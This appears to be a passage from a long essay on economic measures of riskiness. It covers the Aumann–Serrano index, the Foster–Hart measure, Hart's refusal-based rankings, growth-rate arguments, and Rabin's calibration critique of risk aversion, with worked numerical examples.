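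Conflicts like this disappear if a person's absolute risk aversion always falls with wealth, or always rises. Li proves that if such a person accepts a bounded gamble at every level of wealth, they also accept every less risky gamble at every level of wealth. He also shows that only the levels of wealth that the gambles can lead to matter for duality. For example, anyone whose absolute risk aversion stays below 0.13 from 3 below their present wealth to 5 above it accepts A, however cautious they would be if they were poorer than that. *A note on Aumann and Serrano's index of riskiness* (2015) adds that, above some level of wealth, people who reject the less risky of two gambles also reject the riskier one.

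Heller and Schreiber (2020), in *Short-Term Investments and Indices of Risk*, argue that no single index can match the choices of all risk averters, which "arguably, limits the index's objectiveness". The index is still the same for everyone, but the mismatch weakens the claim that it measures what risk averters as a whole are averse to.

### Fair bets

A fair bet has no finite riskiness. Its average is zero, so the average of exp(−αg) rises above 1 as α increases from 0 and never returns to 1. Aumann and Serrano therefore assign infinite riskiness to any gamble whose average is zero or less, on the ground that no risk-averse person accepts one. This makes a coin toss to win or lose 1 as risky as one to win or lose 1,000, although the spread order ranks the second as riskier, as almost everyone would.

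The problem also affects bets that are nearly fair. A coin toss that loses 1 or gains 1.0001 has a riskiness of about 10,000, while one that loses 1,000 or gains 2,000 has a riskiness of only about 2,080. This follows from duality, because someone with a constant absolute risk aversion of 0.0002 refuses the small bet and accepts the large one. The index measures how close to risk-neutral a person must be for a gamble to be worth taking. This depends on the reward as well as the possible harm, so the index does not measure how badly a gamble could hurt someone.

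Schnytzer and Westreich's *A General Index of Inherent Risk* extends the index to gamblers who like risk and to gambles with a negative average, and applies it to roulette and horse betting. The extension is useful there because such bets normally have a negative average.

### The same number without risk aversion

Insurance mathematicians had used the reciprocal of R(g) for decades as the adjustment coefficient, which measures how quickly an insurer's chance of ruin falls as its reserves grow. Meilijson (2008), in *On the adjustment coefficient, drawdowns and Lundberg-type bounds for random walk*, connects the two. If someone plays the same gamble repeatedly, with independent results, their chance of ever being x or more behind is at most exp(−x/R(g)). To derive this bound, let S be the player's running total and α = 1/R(g). Then exp(−αS) starts at 1, and each play leaves its expected value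 equal to its current value. Because exp(−αS) is also never negative, the probability that it ever reaches exp(αx) is at most exp(−αx), and it must reach that level if the player is ever x or more behind.

The chance of ever being 20 behind is at most about 7% for A and about 11% for B, where the bound is exact because B's losses come one unit at a time. B is also more likely than A to put a player any given distance behind. Schreiber (2013), in *Economic Indices of Absolute and Relative Riskiness*, credits Meilijson with the general result that one gamble has a higher index than another if and only if, for all sufficiently large losses, repeated play of the first is more likely to lead to a loss that large.

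This characterisation doesn't refer to anyone's preferences, so it comes closer than duality to a preference-free account of the index. It also explains the effect of dilution. Someone who plays A only when a coin lands heads will take longer to fall 20 behind, but is just as likely to do so eventually.

The long-run chance is limited because it concerns endless play at fixed stakes. Someone who takes each gamble only once has a 50% chance of losing 3 with A and no chance of losing that much with B, so the long-run chance gives them no reason to think B riskier. Using it also assumes that deep losses are the ones to worry about.

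Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) interpret the index differently in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*. They consider a person whose wealth is already uncertain for other reasons, such as investments or health. They prove that if this background risk is independent of a gamble and large enough compared with the gamble's Aumann–Serrano riskiness, accepting the gamble first-degree dominates rejecting it. Everyone who prefers more money to less should then accept it, including people who like risk.

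A background risk with a Laplace distribution shows why the index appears. Its density is proportional to exp(−|w|/λ), where λ sets the width. Far down in the lower tail, adding a gamble g multiplies the probability of ending below any given level by the average of exp(−g/λ). Accepting g can be dominant only if this average is at most 1, which requires λ to be at least R(g). By the theorem of Mu and colleagues, this condition is also sufficient. The standard deviation of the background risk is λ√2, so accepting A becomes dominant when the standard deviation reaches 10.8, and accepting B when it reaches 13.0.

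This argument doesn't use risk aversion, but it depends on the shape of the background risk. If that risk is normally distributed, its lower tail is so thin that no gamble with a possible loss is dominant, unless something like bankruptcy protection limits how far the person's wealth can fall. The exponential function, which described people's tastes in Aumann and Serrano's proof, here describes the tail of their other wealth, and we still need a reason to expect that tail to be exponential.

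### Returns in proportion to wealth

Investors usually think of returns as percentages, so Schreiber distinguishes the absolute return on a share, which is its change in price, from its relative return, which is its later price divided by its present one. He replaces absolute with relative risk aversion in the duality condition. He also replaces homogeneity with the condition that squaring the relative return, as happens if an investor earns the same return twice in a row, doubles the riskiness. Only one index satisfies both conditions, up to a constant multiple. It solves

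E[(relative return)^(−1/R)] = 1.

The two indices can disagree, as they do for a pair of shares that Schreiber uses to compare the two kinds of return:

| | Price now | Price later, with equal probability | Absolute riskiness | Relative riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First share | 1 | 0.9 or 1.2 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Second share | 2 | 1.8 or 2.5 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

The second share has the higher absolute riskiness because buying one puts more money at stake. Relative to its price, it can lose 10% or gain 25%, while the first can lose 10% or gain only 20%.

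Schreiber considers the relative index more relevant in many cases, because the price of a single share hardly matters to investors. The relative index can be infinite even when the absolute index is moderate. An investment that is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 40% gains 5% on average. But someone who keeps reinvesting everything in it loses about 5% per period in the long run, because one gain and one loss together multiply the money invested by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

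Li proposed a similar index for proportional gambles in the same year. To choose between the absolute and the relative index, we have to answer a question about people, namely whether their attitudes to fixed amounts or to proportions of their wealth are the better standard.

### Starting from the index

Aumann and Serrano define risk aversion first and use it to select an index. Shorrer (2014), in *Consistent Indices*, starts instead with any index of riskiness and measures a person's aversion to it by the riskiest small gambles, according to that index, that the person accepts. He then requires *local consistency*, which means that each person, at each level of wealth, has a cut-off and accepts small gambles clearly below it and refuses those clearly above it.

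Some familiar risk measures don't give a useful notion of aversion. With an index built from value at risk, for example, everyone is equally averse. But Shorrer proves that if an index is locally consistent and homogeneous, aversion to it ranks people exactly as the Arrow–Pratt coefficient does. The Arrow–Pratt ranking can therefore be derived from an index instead of being assumed in defining it.

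Many indices pass this test, including some that rank a gamble as riskier than one it dominates. Shorrer therefore adds *global consistency*, which resembles duality but uses aversion derived from the index itself. It requires that if one person is more averse to the index than another at all levels of wealth, and accepts a gamble of any size, then the other accepts every gamble with a lower index. Only Aumann and Serrano's ranking satisfies both requirements and homogeneity.

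Shorrer can also replace global consistency with a condition on one person at a time. Someone who accepts small gambles of a given riskiness at every level of wealth must also accept a large gamble of that riskiness, and someone who always refuses such small gambles must also refuse the large one. This removes the comparison between more and less risk-averse people that raised the suspicion of circularity, but the condition still depends on preferences because it concerns which gambles people accept and refuse.

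Shorrer also shows how an adviser could use the index without knowing a client's utility function. He cites estimates that put the absolute risk aversion of much of the population of rich countries between 0.0000018 and 0.0005 per dollar. People whose risk aversion always stays within this range accept every gamble with a riskiness below $2,000 and refuse every gamble with a riskiness above about $556,000. Rabin's bet, at $2,100, is just above the $2,000 limit, and declining the car insurance is well inside the range between the two limits. For such gambles, an adviser cannot tell from the index alone what a particular client should do.

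Heller and Schreiber go further and argue that the right index depends on the decision. They study investments held for a very short time whose value changes continuously, without jumps. For these, all risk averters agree on a ranking, but it differs from one decision to another:

| Decision | Measure on which all risk averters agree |
|---|---|
| Whether to accept the investment | variance divided by average |
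| How much to invest | variance divided by average |
| How much the chance to invest is worth | standard deviation divided by average |
| How much to give up to avoid the uncertainty | standard deviation |

Doubling an investment doubles the ratio of its variance to its average but leaves the ratio of its standard deviation to its average unchanged. The second ratio suits someone free to choose how much to invest, because they can offset the doubling by investing half as much, and the chance to invest is worth the same as before. When the only choice is to accept or refuse, the first ratio gives the same ranking as Aumann and Serrano's index does for normal gambles. This agreement does not extend to investments whose value can jump.

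## The Foster–Hart measure and Hart's complete rankings, 2009 to the present

If the right index of risk depends on the decision, as Heller and Schreiber argue, one way forward is to pick a decision that almost everyone faces and work out what it requires. Foster and Hart picked the decision whether to refuse a gamble. They consider a person who cannot borrow, is offered a series of gambles and can refuse any of them. Such a person can end up with almost nothing by repeatedly accepting gambles too large for their wealth. Foster and Hart worked out how much wealth a person needs to accept each gamble without running this danger, and proposed that amount as the gamble's riskiness.

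### How much wealth a gamble requires

Suppose someone with wealth of 6 accepts Gamble A. A loss of 3 halves their wealth, and a gain of 5 multiplies it by 11/6, so one loss and one win together multiply it by 11/12. If this person goes on accepting A with the stakes scaled to their current wealth, wins and losses roughly balance in number and wealth shrinks towards zero. Someone who starts with 10 does better, because a loss and a win together multiply wealth by 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. The dividing line is the wealth R at which a loss and a win cancel out:

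(1 − 3/R)(1 + 5/R) = 1,

which gives R = 7.5. For other gambles, each outcome counts according to its probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into an average:

E[log(1 + g/R)] = 0.

The equation has exactly one solution for every gamble with a positive average, a possible loss and finitely many outcomes. As λ = 1/R increases from zero, the left side starts at zero and rises at first, because the gamble's average is positive. Its graph bends downwards, and it falls without limit as λ approaches the point where R equals the worst loss. The left side therefore returns to zero exactly once before that point, so R is always larger than the worst loss. For Gamble B the equation becomes (1 − 1/R)⁷(1 + 15/R) = 1, and R is about 6.2.

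| Gamble | Aumann–Serrano index | Foster–Hart measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Gamble B | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| Lose 100 or gain 105, with equal probability | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Decline insurance on a rental car | 7,491 | 20,039 |
| Gain slightly over 1, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 3.01 | 0.22 | 3.01 |
| Lose 1 or gain 3, with equal probability | 1.64 | 1.5 |

The two measures rank A and B in opposite orders. They also treat rare losses differently. The driver who declines insurance has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $19,900, and anyone with less than that would risk debt by taking the gamble, so the Foster–Hart measure exceeds $19,900. The Aumann–Serrano index can be smaller than the largest possible loss. By the Foster–Hart measure, the almost certain gain of 1 is about twice as risky as the coin toss that loses 1 or gains 3, which few people would accept. But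 the measure does rank the almost certain gain as safer than A, unlike Meyer's definition.

### Why wealth below the threshold leads to ruin

The theorem behind the measure concerns rules that assign each gamble g a critical wealth Q(g), where a person accepts g only if they have at least that much. Critical wealth must scale with the stakes, so a rule that requires 10 for a gamble must require 20 for the same gamble at double stakes. A rule guarantees no bankruptcy if wealth has zero probability of tending to zero over time, for every starting wealth and every sequence of gambles, including sequences in which later gambles depend on earlier results. Foster and Hart assume that every gamble offered is a multiple of one of finitely many basic gambles, and prove that a rule guarantees no bankruptcy if and only if Q(g) is at least R(g) for every gamble g.

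One direction follows from the calculation for A. If a rule accepts some gamble g at a wealth w below R(g), the average of log(1 + g/w) is negative. Someone could keep offering g, scaled to the person's current wealth, and the rule would accept it every time. The logarithm of wealth would fall by a fixed amount per play on average and, by the law of large numbers, without limit.

In the other direction, suppose a person accepts a gamble only when their wealth is at or above the threshold. The average change in the logarithm of their wealth is then never negative, whatever they are offered. Choose any ceiling K for this logarithm, and let c be the most that one accepted gamble can add to it, which is finite because there are only finitely many basic gambles. Until the logarithm first passes K, its distance below K + c is never negative and, on average, never grows. The chance that such a quantity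 ever reaches a level M is at most its starting value divided by M, which tends to zero as M increases. So the person has no chance of sinking towards zero wealth without first passing K. Every path to bankruptcy has a highest point, and so stays below some K, which means that bankruptcy has probability zero.

The rule sets the minimum wealth for accepting a gamble but never obliges anyone to accept one, so a person with 100 may refuse A for any reason. In a second theorem, Foster and Hart let people take any fraction of a gamble. If a person always takes a smaller fraction than the threshold allows, their wealth grows without limit with probability 1. If their rule exceeds that threshold for even one gamble, some sequence of gambles sends their wealth to zero.

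### Avoiding ruin as a goal

Neither the formula nor the theorem refers to anyone's attitude to risk. The logarithm appears because gains and losses multiply wealth when the stakes scale with it, although R is also the wealth at which a person with Bernoulli's utility function is indifferent about whether to take the gamble. The justification appeals only to the goal of avoiding ruin, which almost everyone shares. Of the accounts of risk considered so far that rank every gamble, this one has the strongest claim to be preference-free.

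The claim still depends on the goal. If a person with wealth of 7 keeps accepting A at proportional stakes, one win and one loss together multiply their wealth by 48/49, so a typical player loses half of it in about 67 plays. Average wealth, however, grows by a seventh with each play, which makes it more than 7,000 times larger after 67 plays. The rare players who win far more often than they lose account for this growth. A risk-neutral person would choose to play, knowing that they would almost certainly end up poor. Someone who calls the sequence too risky must care more about what almost certainly happens than about the average.

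Risk-averse people can make the same choice. At a wealth of 5, a loss on A multiplies wealth by 0.4 and a win doubles it. For someone with Cramer's square-root utility, each play at proportional stakes raises expected utility by about 2.3%, although wealth tends to zero in the long run. This person would therefore rather play than stop for any fixed number of plays. They dislike every mean-preserving spread, so they are risk-averse by every definition in expected utility theory, but they do not try to avoid bankruptcy as Foster and Hart define it.

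The guarantee also covers more than most people need, because it protects against an endless sequence of gambles, each of which may be as unfavourable as the rule permits. Someone with wealth of 7 who takes A once ends up with 4 or 12, and is not ruined in either case. The definition of wealth also matters, since a person with a secure salary can lose all their savings and recover. A lender or an investment fund that repeatedly risks its own capital fits the assumptions better.

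### Two rankings from refusals

Hart also derived the measure from preferences. Stochastic dominance compares what people would choose if they had to take one of two gambles, but people can usually refuse both, so Hart compared refusals instead. In his first ranking, acceptance dominance, gamble A is safer than gamble B if every risk averter who refuses A at some level of wealth also refuses B at that level.

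This settles the comparison of A with A at double stakes, which stochastic dominance leaves open. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person must take the doubled gamble or can walk away. The combined gamble loses 6 with probability 1/4, gains 10 with probability 1/4, and otherwise changes nothing. It is a mean-preserving spread of A, so anyone who refuses A refuses it too. A coin toss between a gamble and nothing is acceptable exactly when the gamble itself is, so anyone who refuses A also refuses the doubled gamble. Hart proves that, in general, acceptance dominance holds exactly when stochastic dominance ranks the two gambles after one of them has been mixed with a chance of no change.

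Acceptance dominance does not rank A and B, however. A person with Bernoulli's utility and wealth of 7 accepts B and refuses A, and a person with a constant absolute risk aversion of 0.12 accepts A and refuses B. Hart therefore counted only refusals that hold across a whole range of cases. A refusal depends on a utility function and a level of wealth, so there are two ways to do this.

The first is to hold the utility function fixed and vary wealth. One gamble is safer than another if everyone who refuses it at all levels of wealth also refuses the other at all levels. Hart considers people whose absolute risk aversion never rises with wealth. They refuse A at every level exactly when their absolute risk aversion never falls below 0.131, the reciprocal of A's Aumann–Serrano index. For B, the figure is 0.109. Everyone who always refuses A therefore always refuses B, but not the reverse, so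 B is riskier. Every gamble has such a figure, so this method ranks every pair, and the ranking is the same as Aumann and Serrano's.

The result holds under a weaker condition than refusal at all levels of wealth. Hart shows that if a person in his class refuses the safer gamble at some wealth, they refuse the riskier one once they are poorer by a fixed amount, which is at most the safer gamble's largest loss plus the riskier gamble's largest gain. For example, anyone in the class who refuses A would refuse B if they were 18 poorer.

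The second method holds wealth fixed and varies the utility function. One gamble is safer than another if, at every level of wealth where everyone refuses the first, everyone also refuses the second. Everyone in Hart's class refuses A when wealth is at most 7.5, and refuses B when wealth is at most 6.2. At a wealth of 7, everyone refuses A but someone accepts B, so A is riskier. This method also ranks every pair of gambles, in the same order as the Foster–Hart measure.

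### The people Hart leaves out

Hart considers only people who meet three conditions. They do not become less willing to take a gamble as they get richer. If they refuse a gamble, they still refuse it when the stakes and their wealth grow in the same proportion. And for every gamble, there is some level of wealth that could cover its losses at which they refuse it. Arrow had proposed the first two conditions. Without them, the rankings would not go beyond acceptance dominance, because a person's risk aversion could rise and fall repeatedly with wealth. Hart doubts that it is reasonable to accept a gamble with wealth of $1,000 or $1,002 but refuse it with $1,001.

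The third condition excludes Cramer's square-root utility, because a person with that utility accepts a coin toss that loses 1 or gains 4 at every level of wealth that covers the loss. Together, the three conditions require a relative risk aversion of at least 1, so everyone in the class is at least as cautious as Bernoulli's person. The whole class therefore refuses a gamble if and only if Bernoulli's person refuses it, which is why the second method produces the Foster–Hart measure.

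Without Hart's third condition, the only levels of wealth at which everyone refuses a gamble would be those too small to cover its worst loss. The ranking would then depend only on the worst loss, which is 3 for A and 1 for B. The Aumann–Serrano ranking does not need the third condition, only the assumption that risk aversion does not rise with wealth.

Hart justifies the condition by arguing that someone who accepts a gamble at every level of wealth is not risk-averse enough to be a good judge of its riskiness. He adds that a relative risk aversion of 1 or more seems consistent with how people behave. The first reason assumes some idea of how much risk aversion is enough. It also excludes anyone who rejects Foster and Hart's goal of avoiding ruin. The operational argument and the argument from refusals therefore depend on the same judgement, which serves as a goal in the first and as a condition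 on whose refusals count in the second.

### A family of wealth requirements

A later article drops both bankruptcy and refusals. Foster and Hart (2013), in *A wealth-requirement axiomatization of riskiness*, treat riskiness as the wealth that a gamble requires, and impose four conditions:

- The requirement depends only on the gamble's distribution.
- Doubling the stakes doubles the requirement.
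- Raising a gain or reducing a loss lowers the requirement.
- The requirement takes account of what happens between gambles taken in sequence.

The last condition, the unusual one, concerns gambles taken in sequence. Suppose A requires wealth of 7.5. A person who starts with 7.5 has 12.5 after a win and 4.5 after a loss. If their next gamble requires exactly 12.5 after a win or exactly 4.5 after a loss, they have exactly the required wealth at every stage. The condition is that the whole sequence, viewed as one gamble, must also require 7.5. Otherwise a firm could change its requirement by presenting the same risk in one step instead of two.

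Foster and Hart prove that the measures with all four properties are the critical wealth levels of people with constant relative risk aversion γ of 1 or more. The measure for a given γ is the wealth above which a person with that γ accepts the gamble. The Foster–Hart measure is the case γ = 1, and it gives every gamble the smallest value of any of these measures. Values of γ below 1 are excluded because some gambles would then have no critical wealth, such as the coin toss that Cramer's person always accepts.

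| Relative risk aversion γ | Critical wealth for A | Critical wealth for B | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Cramer's square root, excluded) | 4 | 2.3 | A |
| 1 (Foster–Hart) | 7.5 | 6.2 | A |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | neither |
| 3 | 22.6 | 24.0 | B |

The four conditions thus leave open whether A or B is riskier. The two gambles require the same wealth at γ = 2, and their ranking reverses there. The Foster–Hart ranking follows only if one adds that the requirement should be as low as possible. This rule is sensible if the only purpose is to prevent bankruptcy, since the smallest requirement already does that. A regulator who also wanted to limit large temporary losses could reasonably choose a higher γ, and would rank B as riskier if γ were above 2.

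The family also connects the two indices. As γ grows, the critical wealth for every gamble grows without limit, but critical wealth divided by γ approaches the Aumann–Serrano index, which is 7.7 for A and 9.2 for B. The two indices rank A and B differently because they correspond to opposite ends of the same scale of caution. The size of A's loss relative to wealth is decisive when caution is low, but the fact that B usually loses matters more as caution increases. Foster and Hart also obtain the Aumann–Serrano index directly, by requiring the second gamble in a sequence to be as risky as the first regardless of what the person has won or lost. Two independent plays of A then have the same index as one, 7.7. On the Foster–Hart measure, taking both plays at once requires wealth of 8.6, because after a loss the second play is too large for the wealth that remains.

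None of the four conditions refers to people or to an aversion to spreads. Yet every measure in the family respects the spread order, because people with constant relative risk aversion of 1 or more have concave utility functions. Other axiom systems assume that property. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026), for example, characterises a family of financial risk measures that includes combinations of average and variance. One of its three axioms is strong risk aversion, the condition that a mean-preserving spread never lowers risk. Another is that a sure loss has a risk equal to its amount. The third is that if a fair coin decides which of two losses a person bears, and the person can shift money between heads and tails, the lowest risk they can achieve is the average of the two separate risks. With sure losses of 0 and 10, for instance, shifting 5 leaves a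 loss of 5 either way. Foster and Hart's conditions answer the charge of circularity better, because aversion to spreads follows from them instead of being assumed.

### Continuous outcomes and new information

Foster and Hart's equation may have no solution when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes. Riedel and Hellmann (2013), in *The Foster–Hart Measure of Riskiness for General Gambles*, consider a gamble that is equally likely to result in any amount from a loss of 100 to a gain of 200. Even for someone whose wealth is exactly 100, the average of log(1 + g/100) is log 3 − 1, or about 0.1, which is positive. The equation therefore has no solution, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody should ever take the gamble.

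Riedel and Hellmann approximate the gamble by gambles with finitely many outcomes. With two outcomes, −100 and 200, the riskiness is 200. With four equally likely and evenly spaced outcomes over the same range it is 128, and with seven it is 111. As the number of outcomes grows, the riskiness approaches 100, the largest possible loss, which they take as the riskiness of the original gamble. A loss close to 100 is so improbable that a person with barely 100 can accept the gamble at proportional stakes without going bankrupt. They also prove that the extended measure prevents bankruptcy without assuming a finite number of basic gambles, provided the gains stay within suitable bounds and the largest possible losses do not approach zero.

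They find a less welcome property of the measure. One gamble can be less risky than another today even though it will be at least as risky tomorrow, whatever people learn in the meantime. Suppose a person can have one of two plans, and a coin toss tonight determines which gamble they face tomorrow. After heads, they face A at triple stakes under both plans. After tails, they face A under the first plan and B under the second. Tomorrow the first plan will be at least as risky as the second, since both have a riskiness of 22.5 after heads, while after tails the first has 7.5 and the second 6.2. But today the first plan has a riskiness of 18.9 and the second 19.4. This happens because anyone rich enough to bear A at triple stakes is also rich enough for A to harm the growth of their wealth less than B would. A regulator who applied the measure every day could thus reverse a ranking overnight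 without any news that justified the change.

### When the two indices agree

The indices disagree only about gambles that are large compared with the wealth they require. When the possible gains and losses are small relative to R, both defining equations reduce to roughly the same formula, variance divided by twice the average, so both give 2,100 for the coin toss that loses 100 or gains 105. The indices would also nearly agree about A and B if those gambles were less favourable. If a person had to pay 0.9 to take either gamble, the average gain would fall to 0.1. The Aumann–Serrano index would then be 80 for A and 136 for B, and the Foster–Hart measure would be 80 and 132, so both would rank B as riskier.

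Short-term investments whose value changes continuously are an extreme case of this. Heller and Schreiber find that all risk averters rank such investments in the same order when deciding whether to accept them, though a more risk-averse person may still refuse one that someone else accepts. People who share this ranking may also disagree about how much a particular investment is worth to them. A person with constant absolute risk aversion values a fixed holding of a normally distributed gamble at its average minus half their risk aversion times its variance. Someone nearly risk-neutral ranks such gambles mainly by average and someone very cautious mainly by variance, so no single index can match both rankings.

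Two complete rankings that depend only on distributions can differ without any problem, just as length and weight are both objective but order objects differently. But Aumann and Serrano offered their number as a measure of riskiness, and so did Foster and Hart. To rank A and B, a person has to decide whether to ask how risk-tolerant someone must be to accept each gamble at any wealth, or how rich someone must be to accept it without risking ruin. The distributions do not determine which question to ask.

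### Growth in place of utility

The average of log(1 + g/w) is also the long-run growth rate of wealth when a person with wealth w keeps accepting g at stakes proportional to their wealth. Foster and Hart use this rate only to decide which gambles to refuse, whereas the engineer John Kelly proposed in 1956 that a gambler should maximize it. Taking the whole of a gamble maximizes the rate when the person's wealth equals the critical wealth for γ = 2, which is 15 for both A and B.

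In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), the physicist Ole Peters proposed replacing expected utility with growth rates. Economists average over the outcomes a person might get, which can give a different result from averaging over time, as a person experiences them. The investment that gains 50% or loses 40%, for example, grows on average but shrinks for someone who keeps reinvesting. Peters argued that people maximise the growth of their wealth over time. They therefore behave as if they had Bernoulli's logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiply wealth, and as if they were risk-neutral when gains and losses add to it. Risk aversion would then follow from how wealth changes rather than from a person's tastes. If this were right, economists would not need a separate concept of risk aversion, and the charge of circularity would no longer matter.

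Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in defence of expected utility theory in the same journal in 2020. The theory does not assume that averages over outcomes equal averages over time. Its axioms concern preferences among gambles and apply equally to single and repeated gambles. It averages utilities because of the independence condition, not because of a claim about long-run frequencies. The growth rate needs its own justification for a single choice, because the long run that gives it meaning may never happen.

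Even in a long run, not everyone should maximise growth. Samuelson made this point in 1971 against Kelly's rule. Take a person with wealth of 10 and utility −1/w, whose relative risk aversion is 2. If they accept A repeatedly at proportional stakes, their wealth grows, and they have only about a 2% chance of being worse off after a thousand plays. But the average of 1/w rises by nearly 5% with every play, so accepting gives them lower expected utility than refusing, however many plays there are. The few bad sequences leave them so poor that the lost utility outweighs the gains from all the good ones. Someone who advises this person to accept for the sake of growth is recommending a different attitude to the bad sequences, not correcting a mistake about averages.

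Growth rates do not give an agent-independent ranking of gambles either. At wealth of 15, wealth grows by about 3.2% per play with A and about 2.7% with B. At wealth of 7, it shrinks by 1% per play with A and grows by 0.8% with B. Peters can accept this, since the theory is about what people with different wealth should choose. A greater difficulty is that the theory implies that two people with the same wealth who face the same gambles on the same terms should make the same choices, yet Ann would pay $5 for an even chance of $10 and Bob at most $3. Peters's defenders could answer that one of them sees wealth as changing by addition and the other by multiplication. But if the only evidence for that is what each pays for the bet, the assumed way in which wealth changes plays the same role as a utility function, and economists again infer it from the choices it should explain.

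## Does risk aversion explain any choice? The critics since 2000

An economist who infers Ida's risk aversion from her refusal of Gamble A can't then use it to explain that refusal. To explain anything, her measured risk aversion has to predict a choice she has not yet made.

Expected utility theory does make such predictions. Assume that Ida's absolute risk aversion is constant. Her refusal of A, a coin toss that loses 3 or gains 5, shows that it is at least 0.131. Anyone whose risk aversion exceeds 0.109 refuses B, so Ida should refuse B too, and if she accepts it, the explanation is wrong. A more exact measurement allows more exact predictions. If Ida had instead valued A at 0.22, her absolute risk aversion would be 0.1, which would determine how she should choose among all other gambles, insurance policies and investments. The test has to use choices that played no part in the measurement,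 since a theory with enough adjustable numbers can fit any record of past choices.

### Small bets and large ones

Risk aversion has trouble explaining choices about small bets, even without experimental evidence. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory: A Calibration Theorem*, proved that people who maximise expected utility and are even slightly risk-averse about modest sums must be absurdly risk-averse about large ones. For example, an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse a coin toss that loses $100 or gains $105 at every level of wealth must also refuse one that loses $2,100 or gains a billion dollars.

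A short argument shows why. Let D be the utility that the person would lose by losing $100 today. Since they refuse the bet, a gain of $105 adds at most D. Now imagine them $105 richer. They still refuse, so the next $105 adds no more than the last $100 did. On a concave curve, the last $100 of a $105 gain adds at most 100/105 of what the whole gain adds. The second $105 therefore adds at most D/1.05, the third at most D/1.05², and so on. All these gains together come to less than

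D × (1 + 1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + …) = 21D,

so no prize can be worth 21D. A loss of $2,100 is a loss of $100 twenty-one times over, and on a concave curve each $100 costs at least as much utility as the one before. The loss therefore costs at least 21D, more than any prize can make up for.

Even if nobody refuses the bet at every level of wealth, someone who refuses it today, and would at any wealth up to $10,000 higher, must also refuse a coin toss that loses $4,000 or gains $200,000. Once they are $10,000 richer, each further $105 adds less than a hundredth of D.

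The same problem arises in the earlier example of a person who values a ticket paying €100 or nothing at €30. If that person's absolute risk aversion is constant, it is about 0.018 per euro, and they would refuse to risk €39 on a coin toss for any prize at all. In *It's as if you went into a bathroom in a bar* (2014), the statistician Andrew Gelman objects to a similar example in Wikipedia's entry on risk aversion. The title begins a joke in which an observer sees a man with poor aim wet his own shoes and concludes that he likes wet shoes. Gelman blames the analyst who turns such an answer into a utility curve, not necessarily the person who gave it. A reader of his post credited the mathematical point to the philosopher Bengt Hansson, who described the gambler with the favourite book in 1988.

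In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), Rabin accepts that Bernoulli's idea of diminishing marginal utility probably explains much of people's aversion to large risks, such as uncertainty about their lifetime wealth. But in *Anomalies* (2001), Rabin and Thaler conclude that this explanation is implausible in most cases where economists apply it.

One reply is that Rabin's theorem concerns the utility of wealth. Schechter (2006) reports in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory: A Calibration Exercise* that the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj answered that a utility function for income does not have the problem. Someone who weighs each dollar lost twice as heavily as each dollar gained refuses Rabin's bet at every level of wealth, but accepts a coin toss that loses $2,100 or gains more than $4,200. But this person's choices also depend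 on the starting point. Offered a sure $100 or a coin toss between nothing and $205, they take the coin toss. If they first receive the $100 and are then offered Rabin's bet, they refuse, although the possible final sums are the same. To predict their choices, an economist must therefore also know which starting point they have in mind.

Theories that weight probabilities offer another answer to Rabin's argument if each bet is considered alone. But Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments can apply to these theories when people already face other risks. Suppose someone has straight-line utility and the weighting function h(p) = p^1.06, which gives an even chance a weight of 0.48. They value Rabin's bet alone at about −$1.70 and refuse it, yet accept a coin toss that loses $2,100 or gains $2,300. Now suppose their savings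 will also gain some amount between nothing and $10,000, with every amount equally likely. Taking Rabin's bet as well then raises the value of their whole position by about $2.30, close to the bet's average gain of $2.50, so they accept it. Many people carry risks of that size, so the weighting function can't easily explain why they refuse small bets.

### An economist's phlogiston

Friedman, Isaac, James and Sunder extend the criticism to stakes of every size in *Risky Curves*. They compare curved utility functions to phlogiston, an invisible fluid that chemists once used to explain combustion. Charcoal supposedly burned by releasing phlogiston, and ore became metal by absorbing it. When the weights did not add up, the theory's defenders could give phlogiston a positive mass in some substances and a negative mass in others. Nobody ever isolated phlogiston, but chemists did not abandon the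 theory until Lavoisier offered a better one in the 1780s.

Friedman and colleagues think that economists protect curved utility in a similar way, by adding adjustable numbers. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice, measures gains and losses from a reference point and weights their probabilities. Friedman and colleagues count at least six adjustable numbers in it for each person. The comparison is unfair to anyone who, like Milton Friedman and Savage, never claimed that utility functions exist inside people and asked only that they predict choices. But Friedman and colleagues judge utility functions by their predictions, and find these poor to non-existent outside the setting in which researchers estimated the numbers.

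Catherine Eckel, an economist who measures risk attitudes herself, summarizes the evidence in her 2016 review of the book. Most people appear risk-averse under some methods of measurement and risk-seeking under others. The estimates also change with the size of the stakes, how the experimenters pay participants and the other choices on offer. They barely predict how the same people bid in auctions or make major risky decisions in their lives.

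Eckel had run into the problem in an unpublished 2004 experiment. She and a co-author gave 115 people four measures of risk aversion, two of them choices for real money and two of them survey questions, and repeated all four six weeks later. Each measure gave similar results both times. But the correlations between the two tasks, and between the tasks and the surveys, ranged from −0.11 to 0.24, so a person's rank on one task was a poor predictor of their rank on the other. When she asked an expert on experimental methods what had gone wrong, he said that her "underlying construct needs a little work".

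A stable answer to one task predicts the answer to the same task later, so Ida's refusal of A may well predict that she will refuse A again. This is barely enough to avoid circularity, because a mere habit of refusing A would predict it equally well. Risk aversion is supposed to connect choices about A with choices about B, and both with choices about insurance and investment.

Neither side has a theory that clearly does better. Friedman and colleagues cite two 1994 comparisons, by David Harless and Colin Camerer and by John Hey and Chris Orme, as evidence that elaborate theories add little to expected utility with one adjustable number, or even to plain averages. Eckel cites the same papers to explain why many economists still consider expected utility good enough. Both papers compared how well theories fit laboratory choices, and neither tested predictions about life outside the laboratory.

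### Circumstances instead of tastes

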